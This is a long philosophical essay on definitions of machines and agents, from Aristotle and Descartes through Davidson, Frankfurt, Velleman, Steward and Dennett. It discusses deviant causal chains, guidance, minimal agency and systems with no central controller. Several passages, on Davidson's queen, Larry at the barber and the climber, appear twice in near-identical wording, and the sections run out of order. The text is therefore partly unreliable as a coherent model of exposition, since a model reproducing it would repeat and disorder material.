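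A weaker requirement is that somebody *could* control the thing. *Living Things Are Not (20th Century) Machines* (Bongard and Levin, 2021) includes this in its broad definition of a machine as a system that magnifies or automates an agent's ability to change the world. The system must result from rational design, evolution or both, and its parts must be several steps removed from raw materials. Someone must also be able to control it, whether by physical interference, signals or persuasion. In the paper's example, a 200-kilogram block of aluminium moves only if somebody pushes it, a robot of the same weight may need only a signal, and a person can be given a reason to make the same trip next week.

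This test doesn't require anyone to be in control now. The loom passes without its weaver, since anyone can walk over and pull the lever. The probe no longer responds to radio, but it passes because an astronaut with a screwdriver could still change what it does. The test also rules out very little. A heart passes because a doctor can pace it with small electric pulses, and people pass because they respond to reasons.

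### Something whose causes lie outside it

A machine can also be defined by where its movements come from. Aristotle did not define machines this way, but he gave an influential account of the difference between movements that start inside a person and those that start outside. In Book 3 of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, he calls an act compelled if its moving principle is outside the person and he contributes nothing to it, as when a wind carries him somewhere. He compares this with sailors who throw cargo overboard in a storm. Nobody would choose to do that in calm weather, but Aristotle says it is more like a voluntary act than a compelled one, because the movement of a sailor's limbs starts in the sailor, so it is in his power to act or not.

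Aristotle is asking where the body's movement begins. He can't mean that voluntary movement has no outside causes, because the storm is one of the causes of what the sailors do. The loom's movement begins outside it, in the steam engine. The command to fire the probe's thrusters begins in the probe's own computer, and the heart starts its own beat. If a machine were anything whose moving principle is outside it, the loom would be a machine, but the probe might not be.

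In *Machines and Beings*, Wyard proposes to call a system a machine if we can trace the causes of its behaviour to something outside it, such as programmers or operators. He counts digital computers as machines because they are deterministic. He thinks we have found agency when causal chains disappear, "for all practical purposes", inside an object so complex that our instruments can't follow them. His best example is the human brain and body.

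By this criterion, the loom and the probe are machines even though the weaver is dead and no programmer can reach the probe. The probe's programmers caused its behavior but can no longer control it, just as the gunman can't control the bullet once he has fired it. The heart is probably a machine too, since Wyard says that we can trace the effects of many complex biological systems to external causes. A machine in his sense therefore needs an outside cause but not a controller.

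The other half of the proposal is less convincing, because causes often can't be traced even where there is no agent. A thunderstorm is complex and has plenty of freedom of movement, and nobody can trace the causes of a particular gust inside it. Similarly, if someone connected a computer to a Geiger counter so that each click determined the next letter it printed, no one could trace the letters to a programmer, but the computer would be no more an agent than it was without the counter.

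Wyard acknowledges that some people might call his proposal "a cheap trick", because the search for agency will stop at minds only while we don't know how their lower-level parts work. With more knowledge, we might have to locate agency lower and lower down, until only physics and chemistry remained. He doubts that this will happen, but he offers a reason to hope he is right rather than evidence that he is. A world without agents, he writes, would be a deterministic "block universe", in which past and future are equally fixed, and he doesn't know how to deal with that.

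The admission damages Wyard's account more than he allows. Whether we can trace a causal chain depends on our instruments as well as on the system, so by his test a better brain scanner could turn a person into a machine without changing anything about her. Wyard could say instead that in real agents causal chains *begin* inside, whether or not anyone can trace them. But that requires events in the brain that nothing earlier caused, and it is hard to see how these would differ from the clicks of the Geiger counter.

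The philosopher Denis Walsh draws a distinction that keeps the contrast between inside and outside but doesn't depend on ignorance. *Organisms as Agents of Evolution* (Ball, 2023) describes it as a distinction between object theories, which explain what a thing does by laws external to it, and agent theories, which explain what a thing does by its own purposes. Ball imagines someone dropping a cannonball and a pigeon from the Tower of Pisa. Newton's laws predict where the cannonball goes. The pigeon obeys the same laws, but to predict anything useful about it we have to assume that it doesn't want to hit the ground. We would have to assume this even if a biologist had traced every nerve impulse in the pigeon's wings.

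### Parts that work together

On the broadest definition, a machine is anything with organised parts that together produce an effect, whether or not it has a maker, an operator or an outside cause. Philosophers now usually call this a mechanism. The loom, the probe and the heart all qualify, with or without a controller.

Descartes applied this idea to living bodies. According to Nicholson (2013), in *Organisms*, people had compared bodies to machines since antiquity, but Descartes held that bodies really are machines, only more intricate than the ones we build. He thought that animals were nothing more than this. A human being also had a rational soul, which thought and chose. In the *Discourse on the Method* (1637), he gave two tests for telling a real human being from a machine that looked like one:

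- **Speech.** A machine might utter words, and it might even cry out when someone touched it in a particular place. But it could not arrange words in different ways to answer whatever people said to it, as even the dullest person can.
- **General competence.** A machine might do some things better than we do, but it would fail at others, which would show that it was acting from the arrangement of its parts and not from knowledge.

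Both of Descartes' tests check for an inner controller. He took the human body to be a machine whether or not it passed, and wanted to know whether a soul was directing it. He argued that reason is a universal instrument, useful in all kinds of situations, while a bodily organ needs a special arrangement for each action. No machine could in practice have enough arrangements to deal with everything that happens in life. But he assumed, much as Poe did about chess, that a machine can't apply a general rule to a situation its maker never thought of. Computer programs now hold conversations on almost any subject, so passing the first test is no longer good evidence of a soul.

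Julien Offray de La Mettrie, a French physician, kept Descartes's account of the body and dropped the soul. In *Man a Machine* (1747), he pointed out that fever, opium and hunger change how people think. Descartes could reply that a soul working through a body does worse when the body is in bad condition. La Mettrie's evidence from separated organs was harder to answer. Muscles cut out of an animal still contract when pricked, and a frog's heart can keep beating for an hour outside the frog. These movements, at least, need no soul to direct them. La Mettrie described the human body as a machine that winds its own springs. He did not deny that people act, and he thought that such a machine could feel, think and tell right from wrong.

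Kant thought this was too broad a use of the word. In section 65 of the *Critique of the Power of Judgment* (1790), he pointed out that the wheels of a watch move each other but don't make each other. A watch doesn't produce other watches, replace its missing parts or repair itself, and its maker is outside it. He concluded that a machine has only motive power, while an organism also has formative power, which it passes on to the materials it takes in. Juarrero cites his example of a tree and its leaves, which produce each other.

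On Kant's view, the probe is like the watch, however well it steers, because it doesn't make or maintain itself. Having an operator makes no difference here, since the watch runs without one. The heart is a harder case. It grows with the rest of the body and is already beating when it is still a simple tube in the embryo, but it can't keep itself going without the other organs.

### Whether organisms are machines

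Kant thought that we can only *judge* organisms as if they had purposes, and can't claim to know that they do. *With Kant, Beyond Kant* says that present-day "organisational" theories go further and treat these purposes as real products of causes in living systems. Nicholson builds on such work. He accepts that organisms and machines have a lot in common, since both use energy and have differentiated parts that work together toward some end. But a machine works toward the ends of its maker or user, while an organism works toward its own, above all its continued existence.

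Nicholson borrows an example from Peter McLaughlin. An elephant's heart pumps blood for the good of the elephant, while the pump in an air conditioner helps it run for the good of its owner. Nicholson concludes that the air conditioner as a whole has a function, but that in the elephant only the parts do. He doesn't consider the elephant a machine, but he thinks its organs, considered on their own, are much like machines, because they depend on the rest of the organism to produce and repair them.

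In an organism, the whole also shapes the parts to a degree that is hard to match in a machine. Doubling the size of every wheel in a watch would make the watch bigger, but larger cells don't necessarily make a larger organ. Nicholson describes experiments from the 1940s on newt embryos with abnormal numbers of chromosome sets. Embryos with more sets had larger but fewer cells. In cross-section, a kidney duct had five to eight cells in embryos with one set, three to five in normal embryos with two, and one to three in embryos with five. The duct stayed the same size in all of them.

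Nicholson's argument about thermostats and homing torpedoes is weaker. He says these machines only imitate purposive behaviour, because they still exist when switched off, whereas an organism has to keep working to exist. But seeds can lie almost inactive for years, and a frozen embryo can develop normally after thawing. He could answer that the embryo built itself before the freezing and will do so again afterwards. This is a good answer, but it relies on Kant's point about self-production rather than on whether something still exists when its activity stops.

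Nicholson also writes that "Organisms have no external controls", though a horse can have a rider, and he grants in a footnote that people use domesticated animals for their own ends. His account doesn't require machines to have an operator either. A machine in his sense needs somebody to have given it its ends, but that person may have died since. If a loom tangles its thread after its weaver has died, this is still a fault, even with no one in the room, because people wanted cloth from it.

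The roboticist Bongard and the biologist Levin think the contrast relies on an outdated idea of machines. Engineers no longer design every machine by hand. They can have a program generate random designs, then repeatedly score them and replace the worst with altered copies of the better ones. Some machines also print and assemble almost all of their own parts, which weakens Kant's claim about the watch. Bongard and Levin's group used an evolutionary program to design clusters of frog skin and heart-muscle cells that would move as fast as possible in a simulation. The researchers then built the best designs from living cells by microsurgery. The clusters moved, and they looked nothing like a frog or a tadpole even though their frog DNA was unaltered.

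Such a cluster is hard to classify as an organism or a machine, and Bongard and Levin think we should stop trying. They would place each system on two scales, one running from evolved to designed and the other measuring how autonomous it is. They do accept one real difference for now, which is that an animal's cells, tissues and organs each pursue their own goals, while the parts of today's machines mostly don't.

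Bongard and Levin make a strong case against a sharp line between the natural and the artificial, but Nicholson's distinction between machines and organisms doesn't depend on that line. He says that if biologists built a cell from scratch, and it maintained and repaired itself, it would act on its own behalf despite its origin. When Bongard and Levin answer him by name, they address his later list of what characterizes machines, which is that they are precisely specified, constrained, efficient, and possible to stop and take apart. They show that many modern machines don't fit the list, but it doesn't cover whose ends a machine serves. On that question, their own definition is closer to Nicholson's view than they seem to notice. It requires a machine to extend some agent's ability to change the world, so a wild newt that is no use to anyone isn't a machine.

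Levin continues the argument in *Living Things Are Not Machines (Also, They Totally Are)*, published in Noema, where he complains that many people who deny that living things are machines never specify which machines they mean. That may be true, but Nicholson's paper has a table listing eleven differences between living things and machines.

### Whether a machine can also be an agent

Levin and Watson (2025), in *Machines All the Way Up and Cognition All the Way Down*, trace the dispute to an apparent conflict between the molecular mechanisms in cells and the goal-driven agents that those cells make up. The two conflict only if nothing can be both a machine and an agent, which depends on the definition of a machine.

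| A machine is something that… | Loom, probe, heart | Does it need a controller? | Can it also be an agent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| somebody made for a use | Yes, yes, no | No, only a maker | Yes |
| somebody is operating | No, no, no | Yes, an outside one | Yes, if the operator leaves it choices |
| somebody could control (part of Bongard and Levin's definition) | Yes, yes, yes | No | Yes |
| has causes we can trace outside (Wyard) | Yes, yes, probably | No, only outside causes | No |
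| has parts that together produce an effect | Yes, yes, yes | No | Yes |
| serves only ends that others gave it (Nicholson) | Yes, yes, nearly | No, only someone who gave it its ends | No, if agents need ends of their own |

Only the second definition makes a controller necessary, and it is the least plausible of the six. Someone who accepts it can say that the loom stopped being a machine when the weaver died. But that doesn't show whether the loom became an agent, because the definition allows a thing to be both a machine and an agent, or neither.

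Wyard's definition makes machines and agents mutually exclusive, but only because he defines agency as what we find when we can trace causes no further. Under the definition most philosophers would give, an agent is something that acts for reasons, so a person is still an agent even if we can trace her reasons to her upbringing.

Nicholson has the best case for separating machines from agents, since a thing with no ends of its own has nothing to act for. But the word "only" in the table matters, because a thing can serve someone else's ends and also have its own. People have bred sheepdogs for centuries to serve shepherds' ends, and Bongard and Levin count domesticated animals as machines for this sort of reason. A sheepdog also eats when it is hungry and runs from a bull, and it does these things for itself. Nicholson would say that the shepherd has given an organism an extra function. On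 either description the dog is an agent, even when the shepherd isn't directing it.

Davidson argues that when a queen kills a king by pouring poison into his ear, the killing is the same event as the movement of her hand, described by one of its effects. Once she has poured the poison, she has nothing left to do. The Stanford entry quotes his conclusion that "we never do more than move our bodies: the rest is up to nature". He used "move" broadly enough to include standing still. A gunman therefore still kills with his bullet, even though he can't correct its path after firing.

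To explain what makes behaviour intentional, Davidson proposed in 1963 that someone who acts for a reason has a favourable attitude, such as a desire, toward some kind of action and believes that what she is doing is of that kind. The attitude and the belief together cause the action. Followers of the later Wittgenstein denied that they cause it. A. I. Melden argued that a driver can't count as signalling on purpose unless he wants to signal, so the want and the act are logically connected, whereas a cause should be logically independent of its effect. But whether two events look independent depends on how we describe them. A sunburn by definition comes from exposure to the sun, and the sun still causes it.

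Davidson argues that without causes we can't tell the reason someone acted on from a reason she merely had. In the Stanford entry's example, Larry goes to Gus the barber because he wants a haircut. He would also like a cream soda and believes that Gus sells it. Either desire gives him a reason to go, but he went only for the haircut. Davidson's explanation is that only the desire for a haircut caused him to go. Some philosophers answer that Larry would still have gone if Gus didn't sell soda, and would have stayed at home if Gus didn't cut hair, and that these facts don't require mental causes. That is possible, but a causal connection is the obvious explanation of these facts.

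### The climber

The right mental states can cause the right movement without the person doing anything, and Davidson himself supplied the best-known example. A climber holding another man on a rope wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and knows that loosening his grip would achieve this. The thought unnerves him so much that his hand opens. His desire and belief would have justified letting go, and they cause his hand to open, but he doesn't let go on purpose.

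## What makes behaviour an agent's own

A sheepdog that runs from a bull is doing something. If the bull catches the dog and tosses it over a hedge, the dog may travel just as far in the same direction, but now something is happening to it. Philosophers call the task of explaining this difference the problem of action, and they usually illustrate it with someone raising an arm. Wittgenstein asked what is left over if we subtract the fact that someone's arm goes up from the fact that she raises it. When a sleeper's arm goes up because somebody tickled her, nothing is left over. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action*, Descartes, Hobbes and Hume thought that the remainder is a mental cause, such as a desire or an act of will.

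"Acting" here means more than having effects. A fire acts on the log it burns, and Hyman, in *Three Fallacies about Action*, calls it a fallacy to think that human beings are sometimes active while everything else is always passive. But a fire isn't trying to do anything, whereas a cat stalking a bird is.

### Three ways to spill coffee

The most influential modern account is Donald Davidson's. In *Essays on Actions and Events*, a collection of his papers from 1963 onwards, Davidson (2001) describes an ordinary morning. Someone practising the violin wakes him. He gets up, shaves, goes downstairs, stumbles on the edge of a rug, and spills his coffee while fumbling for the newspaper. He did some of these things, such as shaving, and others, such as stumbling, happened to him. The grammar of a sentence doesn't show which kind it describes, since "I contracted malaria" has the same form as "I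 drugged the sentry".

If a man spills his coffee on purpose, spilling it is his action. It is also his action if he means to spill his tea and doesn't know that the cup contains coffee, although he doesn't spill the coffee intentionally. But if somebody jiggles his hand, the spill isn't his action, even though it is still correct to say that he spilled the coffee.

Davidson says the tea-drinker is an agent because he was doing something intentionally, namely emptying his cup. Emptying the cup and spilling the coffee were one event under two descriptions. In general, a person is the agent of an event if he did it intentionally under some true description. Hamlet killed Polonius, though he meant only to kill the man behind the curtain, because the two killings were the same event. Nobody can misread a sign on purpose, but a misreading is an action because the person was trying to read. Davidson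 also imagines a naval officer who presses a button to call for a cup of tea and instead fires a torpedo that sinks the *Bismarck*. The officer sank the ship, because he pressed the button intentionally. If a wave had thrown him against the button, the ship would still have sunk, but he would not have been the agent.

On this account, an agent's actions can have results that she no longer controls. Davidson argues that when a queen pours poison into a king's ear, her killing him is the same event as the movement of her hand, described by one of its effects. Once she has moved her hand, she doesn't have to do anything more for the king to die. Davidson concluded, as quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that "we never do more than move our bodies: the rest is up to nature". He counted standing still as a way of moving the body. So the gunman kills his victim even though he can't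 correct the bullet after firing it.

Davidson gave one account of what makes an action intentional. In 1963 he proposed that someone who acts for a reason has a favourable attitude, such as a desire, toward some kind of action, and believes that what she is doing is of that kind. He added that the attitude and the belief together cause the action. Some followers of the later Wittgenstein denied that they cause it. A. I. Melden argued that a driver can't count as signalling on purpose unless he wants to signal, so the want and the act are logically connected, whereas a cause and its effect should be logically independent. But whether two events look independent depends on how we describe them. A sunburn comes from exposure to the sun by definition, and the sun still causes it.

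Davidson argues that without causes we can't tell the reason someone acted on from a reason she merely had. In the encyclopedia's example, Larry goes to Gus the barber because he wants a haircut. He would also like a cream soda and believes that Gus sells it. Either desire would make sense of the trip, but he went only for the haircut. Davidson's explanation is that only the desire for a haircut caused him to go. Some philosophers reply that Larry would still have gone if Gus had sold no soda, but would have stayed at home if Gus had cut no hair, and that these facts don't require mental causes. They may be right, but a causal connection is the obvious explanation for these facts.

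### The climber

The right mental states can cause the right movement without the person doing anything, and Davidson himself supplied the best-known example. A climber is holding another man on a rope. He wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he knows that loosening his grip would rid him of both. The thought so unnerves him that his hand opens. His desire and belief gave him a reason to let go and caused his hand to open, but he didn't let go on purpose.

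Philosophers call this a deviant causal chain. The chain can also go wrong outside the body. In an example that Davidson credits to Daniel Bennett, a man shoots at his enemy and misses, but the shot stampedes a herd of wild pigs that trample the enemy to death. David Armstrong suggested that the chain must follow the agent's own reasoning. The gunman expected the bullet to kill his enemy and didn't consider the pigs, so this rule may deal with his case. It doesn't deal with the climber's, because his chain goes wrong between his wish and the movement of his hand. Adding that the climber must have *wanted* to loosen his grip doesn't help, since that want could unnerve him too. Davidson wrote that he despaired of spelling out how attitudes must cause an action if they are to be the agent's reasons for it.

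Elizabeth Anscombe's account of intentional action, the main rival to the causal one, starts from what the agent knows. If someone asks a man why he is pumping water, and he truthfully answers that he wasn't aware he was, he wasn't pumping it intentionally. On her view, an agent knows what he is doing without observing himself, whereas the climber would find out that he was letting go only when he felt the rope slip. This seems right about the climber, but Davidson has a counterexample to the general claim. A man making ten carbon copies as he writes may be making them intentionally without knowing that he is succeeding.

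Di Nucci (2013), in *Action, Deviance, and Guidance*, argues that the cases of the climber and the pigs are convincing because control is missing from both. Nobody controls a herd of wild pigs, and the climber has lost control of his hand. If action requires control as well as the right mental causes, a theory based only on mental causes is incomplete. Di Nucci grants that this doesn't yet refute the causal theory, because its defenders might explain control in causal terms.

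Shepherd (2013), in *The contours of control*, starts from the idea that an agent in control of something could do it again, even if conditions changed a little. He describes Frankie, a hopeless baseball player who shuts his eyes, intends to hit a home run, swings and hits one. Frankie's intention caused exactly what he intended. But he would probably have missed if the ball had arrived an inch higher or a mile an hour faster, so the home run was not an exercise of control. Bill, a darts player, aims at the bullseye in a hundred different circumstances. He hits it 11 times, lands within an inch of it 46 times and within five inches 82 times. For Shepherd, Bill's control is his rate of success, which depends on how much accuracy we ask for and over what range of conditions.

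Shepherd then says that a mental state causes behaviour in the right way if two conditions hold:

1. The behaviour matches the agent's intention about as closely as it normally would across a large and well-selected set of possible circumstances.
2. It comes about through the causal pathway that normally produces the agent's successes across that set.

In an example from Alfred Mele, a philosopher intends to knock over a glass to distract a commentator, and the intention upsets him so much that his hand shakes and knocks it over. If the glass had been a foot to the left, his hand would have missed it. When he succeeds in knocking something over, it is not normally because nerves make his hand shake, so Shepherd's definition excludes this case.

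The climber is harder to exclude because letting go takes no aim. Imagine a climber whose nerves fail every time he wants to drop his partner. His desire would normally work through panic, and it would do so at most heights and in most weather. Shepherd could reply by adding more varied circumstances. Christopher Peacocke, John Bishop and others have proposed that a movement must be sensitive to what the situation requires. An unnerved hand lacks feedback, so it wouldn't work itself free if the rope were sticky. And if the climber remembered that a latch fastened the rope to his hips, panic wouldn't make him reach down and undo it.

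This is probably the right repair, but it makes the result depend on which circumstances belong in the set. Shepherd asks for a large set that holds the agent's powers fixed in some principled way. He also says a set is well selected if it gives "an interesting measure" of the agent's control. This is nearly circular, since he uses the set to define control.

### The spider and the strings

Harry Frankfurt thought the search for the right causes was a mistake. In *The Problem of Action* (1978), he argued that a movement is an action if the agent is guiding it while it happens, whatever caused it. He compared a spider walking along the ground with a spider whose legs make the same movements because a boy is pulling strings tied to them. The first spider is moving its legs, but the movements merely happen to the second because it isn't guiding them.

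If a boy makes a spider walk by pulling strings tied to its legs, the walk isn't the spider's own, because he is steering it. If he cuts the strings and the spider runs off, it is acting, and nothing outside is steering it. So lacking an outside controller doesn't stop a thing from being an agent, but it doesn't make it one either. A marionette with its strings cut falls in a heap, and a spider whose legs twitch after a dose of poison isn't walking, though nobody is controlling either of them.

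Frankfurt also used the spider to argue against accounts like Davidson's. As the lecture notes *Mind and Reality* present the argument, spiders sometimes act and sometimes merely undergo movements, and the contrast is the same in human lives. Spiders have no intentions and don't deliberate, so intention can't explain the contrast in spiders. If the contrast is the same in people, intention can't explain it in them either. The doubtful step is the claim that the contrast is the same. Davidson's defenders can say that people share one kind of activity with spiders and are also capable of another. An older entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes this view, and lists the spider's goal-directed activity as a level between involuntary behaviour and intentional action.

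Frankfurt explains guidance with a driver whose car is coasting downhill. Gravity alone moves the car, and if the driver is happy with its speed and direction, he may never touch the wheel or the brake. The car is still under his guidance because he is ready to intervene and able to do so effectively. If he fell asleep, the car might follow the same path down the hill with nobody guiding it. Di Nucci points out that it matters that guidance can be passive in this way, because if guiding were always something the agent did, it would itself be an action, and Frankfurt would be explaining action in terms of action.

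The trouble is that bodies have many mechanisms that stand ready to make corrections. In Frankfurt's example, which Carter recounts, a person's pupils dilate when the light fades. The movement is purposive in Frankfurt's sense, since a mechanism adjusts it to compensate for interference, but the person isn't guiding it. Frankfurt says that when we act, the working of such a mechanism *is* our guidance, but he gives little help in telling when this is so. Perhaps the difference is that the mechanisms behind walking draw on what the whole animal perceives and needs, while the pupil responds mostly to light. Guidance would then be a matter of degree, with breathing somewhere in the middle.

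In a separate paper, Di Nucci argues that the guidance view conflicts with an example Frankfurt published in 1969. In that example, a man acts entirely on his own, but a hidden observer would have stepped in if the man had been about to do anything else. If acting requires being in a position to change course, the observer seems to have taken away the man's agency without intervening.

### Whether the agent drops out

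In the most common version of the causal theory today, a desire and a belief cause an intention, and the intention causes the body to move. David Velleman called this the standard story of action and objected in 1992 that the person in it does nothing and is only the place where these events happen.

Velleman describes a man who meets an old friend to settle a small difference. The man's remarks grow sharper until the two part in anger. Later he realises that old grievances had built up into a decision to end the friendship, and that this decision had sharpened his remarks. His desires caused the decision, which caused what he said, and no panic or stampede intervened. But he may well feel that the decision formed in him without his having made it.

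Velleman looks for an ordinary mental state, rather than a new kind of cause, that does the job we credit to the agent. Someone who deliberates stands back from her motives and adds force to those that give her the better reasons. Velleman proposes that this added force is itself a motive, a desire to act in accordance with reasons. She can stand back from any other motive and ask whether to follow it, but she can't do this with the desire to act on reasons, because asking whether there is a good reason to follow it is already following it. Velleman therefore counts what this desire contributes to her action as her own contribution.

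The obvious objection is that Velleman has only added another desire. If an agent's other desires can move her body while she looks on, why should this one count as her? Velleman can answer that she acts whenever something in her does the agent's job, just as a person digests her lunch when her stomach and gut do. This is a fair answer, but Davidson can similarly say that she reaches for a glass when her desires and beliefs move her hand in the normal way.

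Giving in to temptation is also a problem for Velleman. Davidson mentions a man who has wanted all his life to drink a can of paint and finally does, without believing even then that it is worth doing. The man didn't act on his desire to follow the better reasons, yet he is still the one who drank the paint. Velleman would call this less than full-blooded action. His account is therefore best read as a theory of human action at its most deliberate, and it doesn't show that the agent is missing from everything else people do.

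### Agents as causes

Another way to give the agent a role in explaining an action is to treat her as its cause. Thomas Reid, a Scottish philosopher, argued in 1788 that a cause in the strict sense is a being that has a power and exerts it. He held that motives are not causes in this sense and compared them to advice, which a person remains free to ignore. In a 1964 lecture, Roderick Chisholm revived the view with Aristotle's example of a man whose hand moves a staff, which moves a stone. Chisholm held that the man makes something happen in his own brain and that nothing makes him do so. He described each of us, when we really act, as "a prime mover unmoved".

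Davidson posed a dilemma for this view. Suppose a woman causes the simplest thing she does, such as moving her finger. If her causing it is a separate, earlier event, and she does that too, moving her finger wasn't the simplest thing she did. If she doesn't do it, the theory explains her action by a causing that nobody does, which is more obscure than what we started with. But if her causing the movement is not a separate event, saying she caused it adds nothing to saying she did it. Davidson adds that when we say a brick broke a window, we can go on to say that the brick's *motion* broke it and look for a law about moving bricks, but agent-causalists don't allow a similar expansion when an agent causes something.

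One reply, from Maria Alvarez and John Hyman, is that agents don't cause their actions. On their view, a woman causes her finger to rise, and her action is her causing it. This avoids the dilemma, but it leaves open what her causing consists in. C. D. Broad raised another difficulty in 1934. The woman was there all morning, so her existence can't explain why the finger rose at ten o'clock and not at nine. If we explain the timing by some change in her, such as a new desire, then that change, and not the woman, seems to be the cause.

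Helen Steward, in *A Metaphysics for Freedom* (2012), extends the agent's power to many animals. She thinks an agent settles things that were not already settled. When a fox reaches a road, it is up to the fox whether it crosses now or waits. If the past and the laws of nature had already fixed that it would wait, the fox would have settled nothing. Steward concludes that if determinism is true, there are no agents, human or otherwise. She requires an agent to have a body it can move, some form of subjective experience, and at least simple states such as wanting and perceiving, but it need not deliberate or have reasons it could state.

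It is hard to see how a lack of determinism helps make the fox an agent. If its past and its nature leave both outcomes open, whether it crosses may seem to be luck. Random events in its nerves would make it less predictable without giving it control, just as wiring a Geiger counter to a computer doesn't make the computer an agent. Steward replies that the undetermined event is the whole fox exercising a power to direct its parts, not a random event in its nerves. But a fox in a deterministic world could also look both ways, notice a lorry and wait, using the same information to avoid the same danger. If control requires feedback, the past would have caused the fox's behaviour without controlling it, so it isn't clear what the fox would lack. Steward's claim that the *whole animal* acts is more persuasive, and one can accept it without her view of determinism.

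### The least an agent can be

Xabier Barandiaran, Ezequiel Di Paolo and Marieke Rohde approached the subject from biology and robotics. In a 2009 paper, *Defining Agency*, they looked for the minimum that a system must do to be an agent, and proposed three conditions:

- **Individuality.** The system itself maintains the difference between what belongs to it and what doesn't. An observer doesn't have to draw the boundary.
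- **Asymmetry.** The system is a source of its exchanges with its surroundings and adjusts them. It doesn't merely undergo them.
- **Normativity.** The system regulates this activity by some standard of its own, so that its behaviour can go well or badly *for it*.

The bacterium *E. coli* keeps up its own boundary by using food to build and repair its membrane and the machinery inside. It drives its own tails and swims for longer stretches when conditions are improving, which satisfies asymmetry. Drifting in a current is not its action. It also has a standard of its own, because it will die if it can't keep its metabolism going, and it can fail by that standard. Julius Adler showed in 1969 that *E. coli* swims toward certain chemicals even when it can't use them as food. We can call this a mistake without supposing that anyone designed the bacterium or had plans for it.

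A thermostat arguably satisfies asymmetry, since it changes the room's temperature by switching the heater on and off. It doesn't satisfy the other two conditions. It does nothing to produce or maintain its casing, and we can draw its boundary around the box on the wall or around the whole heating system as we please. Its standard is the temperature the householder set, and if the room freezes, that is bad for her but not for the thermostat. If she moved out, the thermostat still wouldn't become an agent, because it would have neither a boundary nor a standard of its own.

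Biological survival may be too narrow a source of standards. A salmon that swims upriver to spawn and die is acting, though not to keep itself alive, and people starve themselves for causes. Barandiaran and his co-authors allow for standards that don't come directly from metabolism, but allowing these more freely makes it harder to exclude a device whose standards came from its makers. A robot that learned habits and worked to preserve them would be a difficult case. Their conditions still explain, better than Frankfurt does, why a correcting mechanism may not be an agent. The mechanism in the pupil corrects for changes in the light, but it has no separate existence to maintain and no standard apart from the animal's good.

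### Whether an agent needs a mind or an inner controller

Minimal agency requires no mind, at least if a mind involves beliefs or experience. Frankfurt's account doesn't require one either, though the spider in his example may have one. Davidson, Anscombe and Shepherd are mainly concerned with intentional action, which does require a mind. Someone could therefore deny that a bacterium acts intentionally and still call it an agent. Velleman's agent must also be able to weigh reasons. Reid and Chisholm's agents have minds too, while Steward requires only a simple one.

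Few of these accounts require an inner controller. For Davidson, a belief is a state of the person, and no part of her has to collect her beliefs and issue orders to the rest. Velleman comes closer to requiring one, since he gives the agent's role to a single motive, but that motive works within the person's thinking and doesn't gather her information by itself. Reid believed that the mind was immaterial and distinct from the body it moved, which makes it an inner controller of the body. Steward rejects any such division because she holds that the whole animal acts. Someone who tried to complete Frankfurt's account by finding a part of the spider that guides its movements would have to say what guides that part, and so on.

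*E. coli* has something like a controller for swimming. Clusters of receptors, mostly at the ends of the cell, detect chemicals and signal the motors that turn its tails. But they don't run its metabolism, repair its membrane or control when it divides. Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde don't require an agent to have a part that does all this, and *E. coli* lives without one.

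## Systems with no one in charge: brains, insect colonies, groups and markets

*E. coli* has no part that runs the whole cell. A person's brain, though, may seem to contain something in charge of the rest of her, like the homunculus, or little man, that Dennett rejected. If every agent needed an inner controller, and the controller had to be an agent too, there would be no agents. The homunculus would need a smaller homunculus inside it, which would need a smaller one again. A head has limited room, so the series would have to stop at something with no inner controller, which therefore wouldn't be an agent. The next homunculus up would then have no agent inside it, so it wouldn't be an agent either, and the same would go for all the others and for the person.

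People are agents, so at least one of the assumptions is false. A brain might have no central controller, or it might have one that isn't a little man.

### Dennett's committee and the termites

Dennett took his strategy of breaking the homunculus into ever stupider ones from the AI programmers of the 1970s. To design a computer that understood questions in English, a programmer drew a flow chart of evaluators, rememberers and overseers, then split each of these into simpler parts. She could stop when a part only had to pick the larger of two numbers, because a simple device can do that. In *Competition in the brain*, Dennett (2008) still thought the strategy was basically right, but he regretted calling the team a committee.

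The word suggested orderly sharing, as in a computer, where every circuit gets the power it needs and a scheduler allocates processor time. In his later view, neurons have to compete for energy and raw materials, which they win by gaining influence in their networks. He didn't think this made them conscious, and joked that if neurons are conscious, so is athlete's foot, since neurons are distantly related to fungal cells.

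The change helps with the regress even if neurons don't really want anything. If groups of neurons compete to move an arm, one group can win without anything comparing them and choosing. The committee then doesn't need a chairman to hear its members out and settle their disputes, which would bring back the homunculus.

Ismael (2006), in *Saving the Baby*, quotes a passage about termites by Dennett and the psychologist Nicholas Humphrey. A termite colony builds elaborate mounds, gets to know its territory and sends raiding parties against other colonies. Yet each termite goes about its own business, and none has a plan for the colony. Dennett and Humphrey claim that most systems on Earth that seem to have central controllers, including people, don't have them.

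A termite colony is a self-organising system, which means that its order comes from local interactions between its parts. *Self-Organization and Self-Governance* (Ismael 2010) gives the example of slime mould, which usually lives as separate cells. When food runs short, the cells give off a chemical. Cells that detect it give off more, and all of them move toward the place where it is strongest. There they form a stalk with a cap and release spores. Nothing directs the cells to gather, although it looks as if something does.

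If no part of the brain is in charge, it is unclear what "I" refers to. In *The Self as a Center of Narrative Gravity*, Dennett (1992) compares a self to a centre of gravity. We can use a chair's centre of gravity to predict when it will tip over, but it isn't one of the chair's atoms. Dennett imagines a robot on wheels that writes a novel beginning "Call me Gilbert". If somebody hits the robot with a baseball bat, Gilbert soon gets hit in the story. If somebody lets the robot out of a closet, it sends a thank-you note signed "Gilbert". Nothing inside the robot's computer is Gilbert, but the story still helps us make sense of what the robot does. Dennett thinks a human self is a fictional character of roughly this kind.

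A centre of gravity doesn't push the chair over, though, and Gilbert doesn't drive the robot. If selves are like them, the story a person tells about herself has no effect on what she does.

### Ismael's ship

Ismael agrees that there is no little man, but she thinks that a person can still have a real centre of control. Her example is a ship that steers by a map. She counts the crew, the instruments and the computers as parts of the ship, which works in a cycle:

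1. The crew take sightings and read the instruments.
2. They turn the readings into a position and mark it on the map.
3. An officer or a computer compares the position with the destination, weighs up the possible routes and picks a heading.
4. The crew turn the heading into settings for the rudder and the engines.
5. The ship moves, and the next readings reflect where it has got to.

The crew can do their jobs without knowing where the ship is. In Ismael's later paper, even the captain and officers have no overall plan in their heads. All the information comes together only in the map, which could be a sheet of paper or a pattern spread across a computer's memory.

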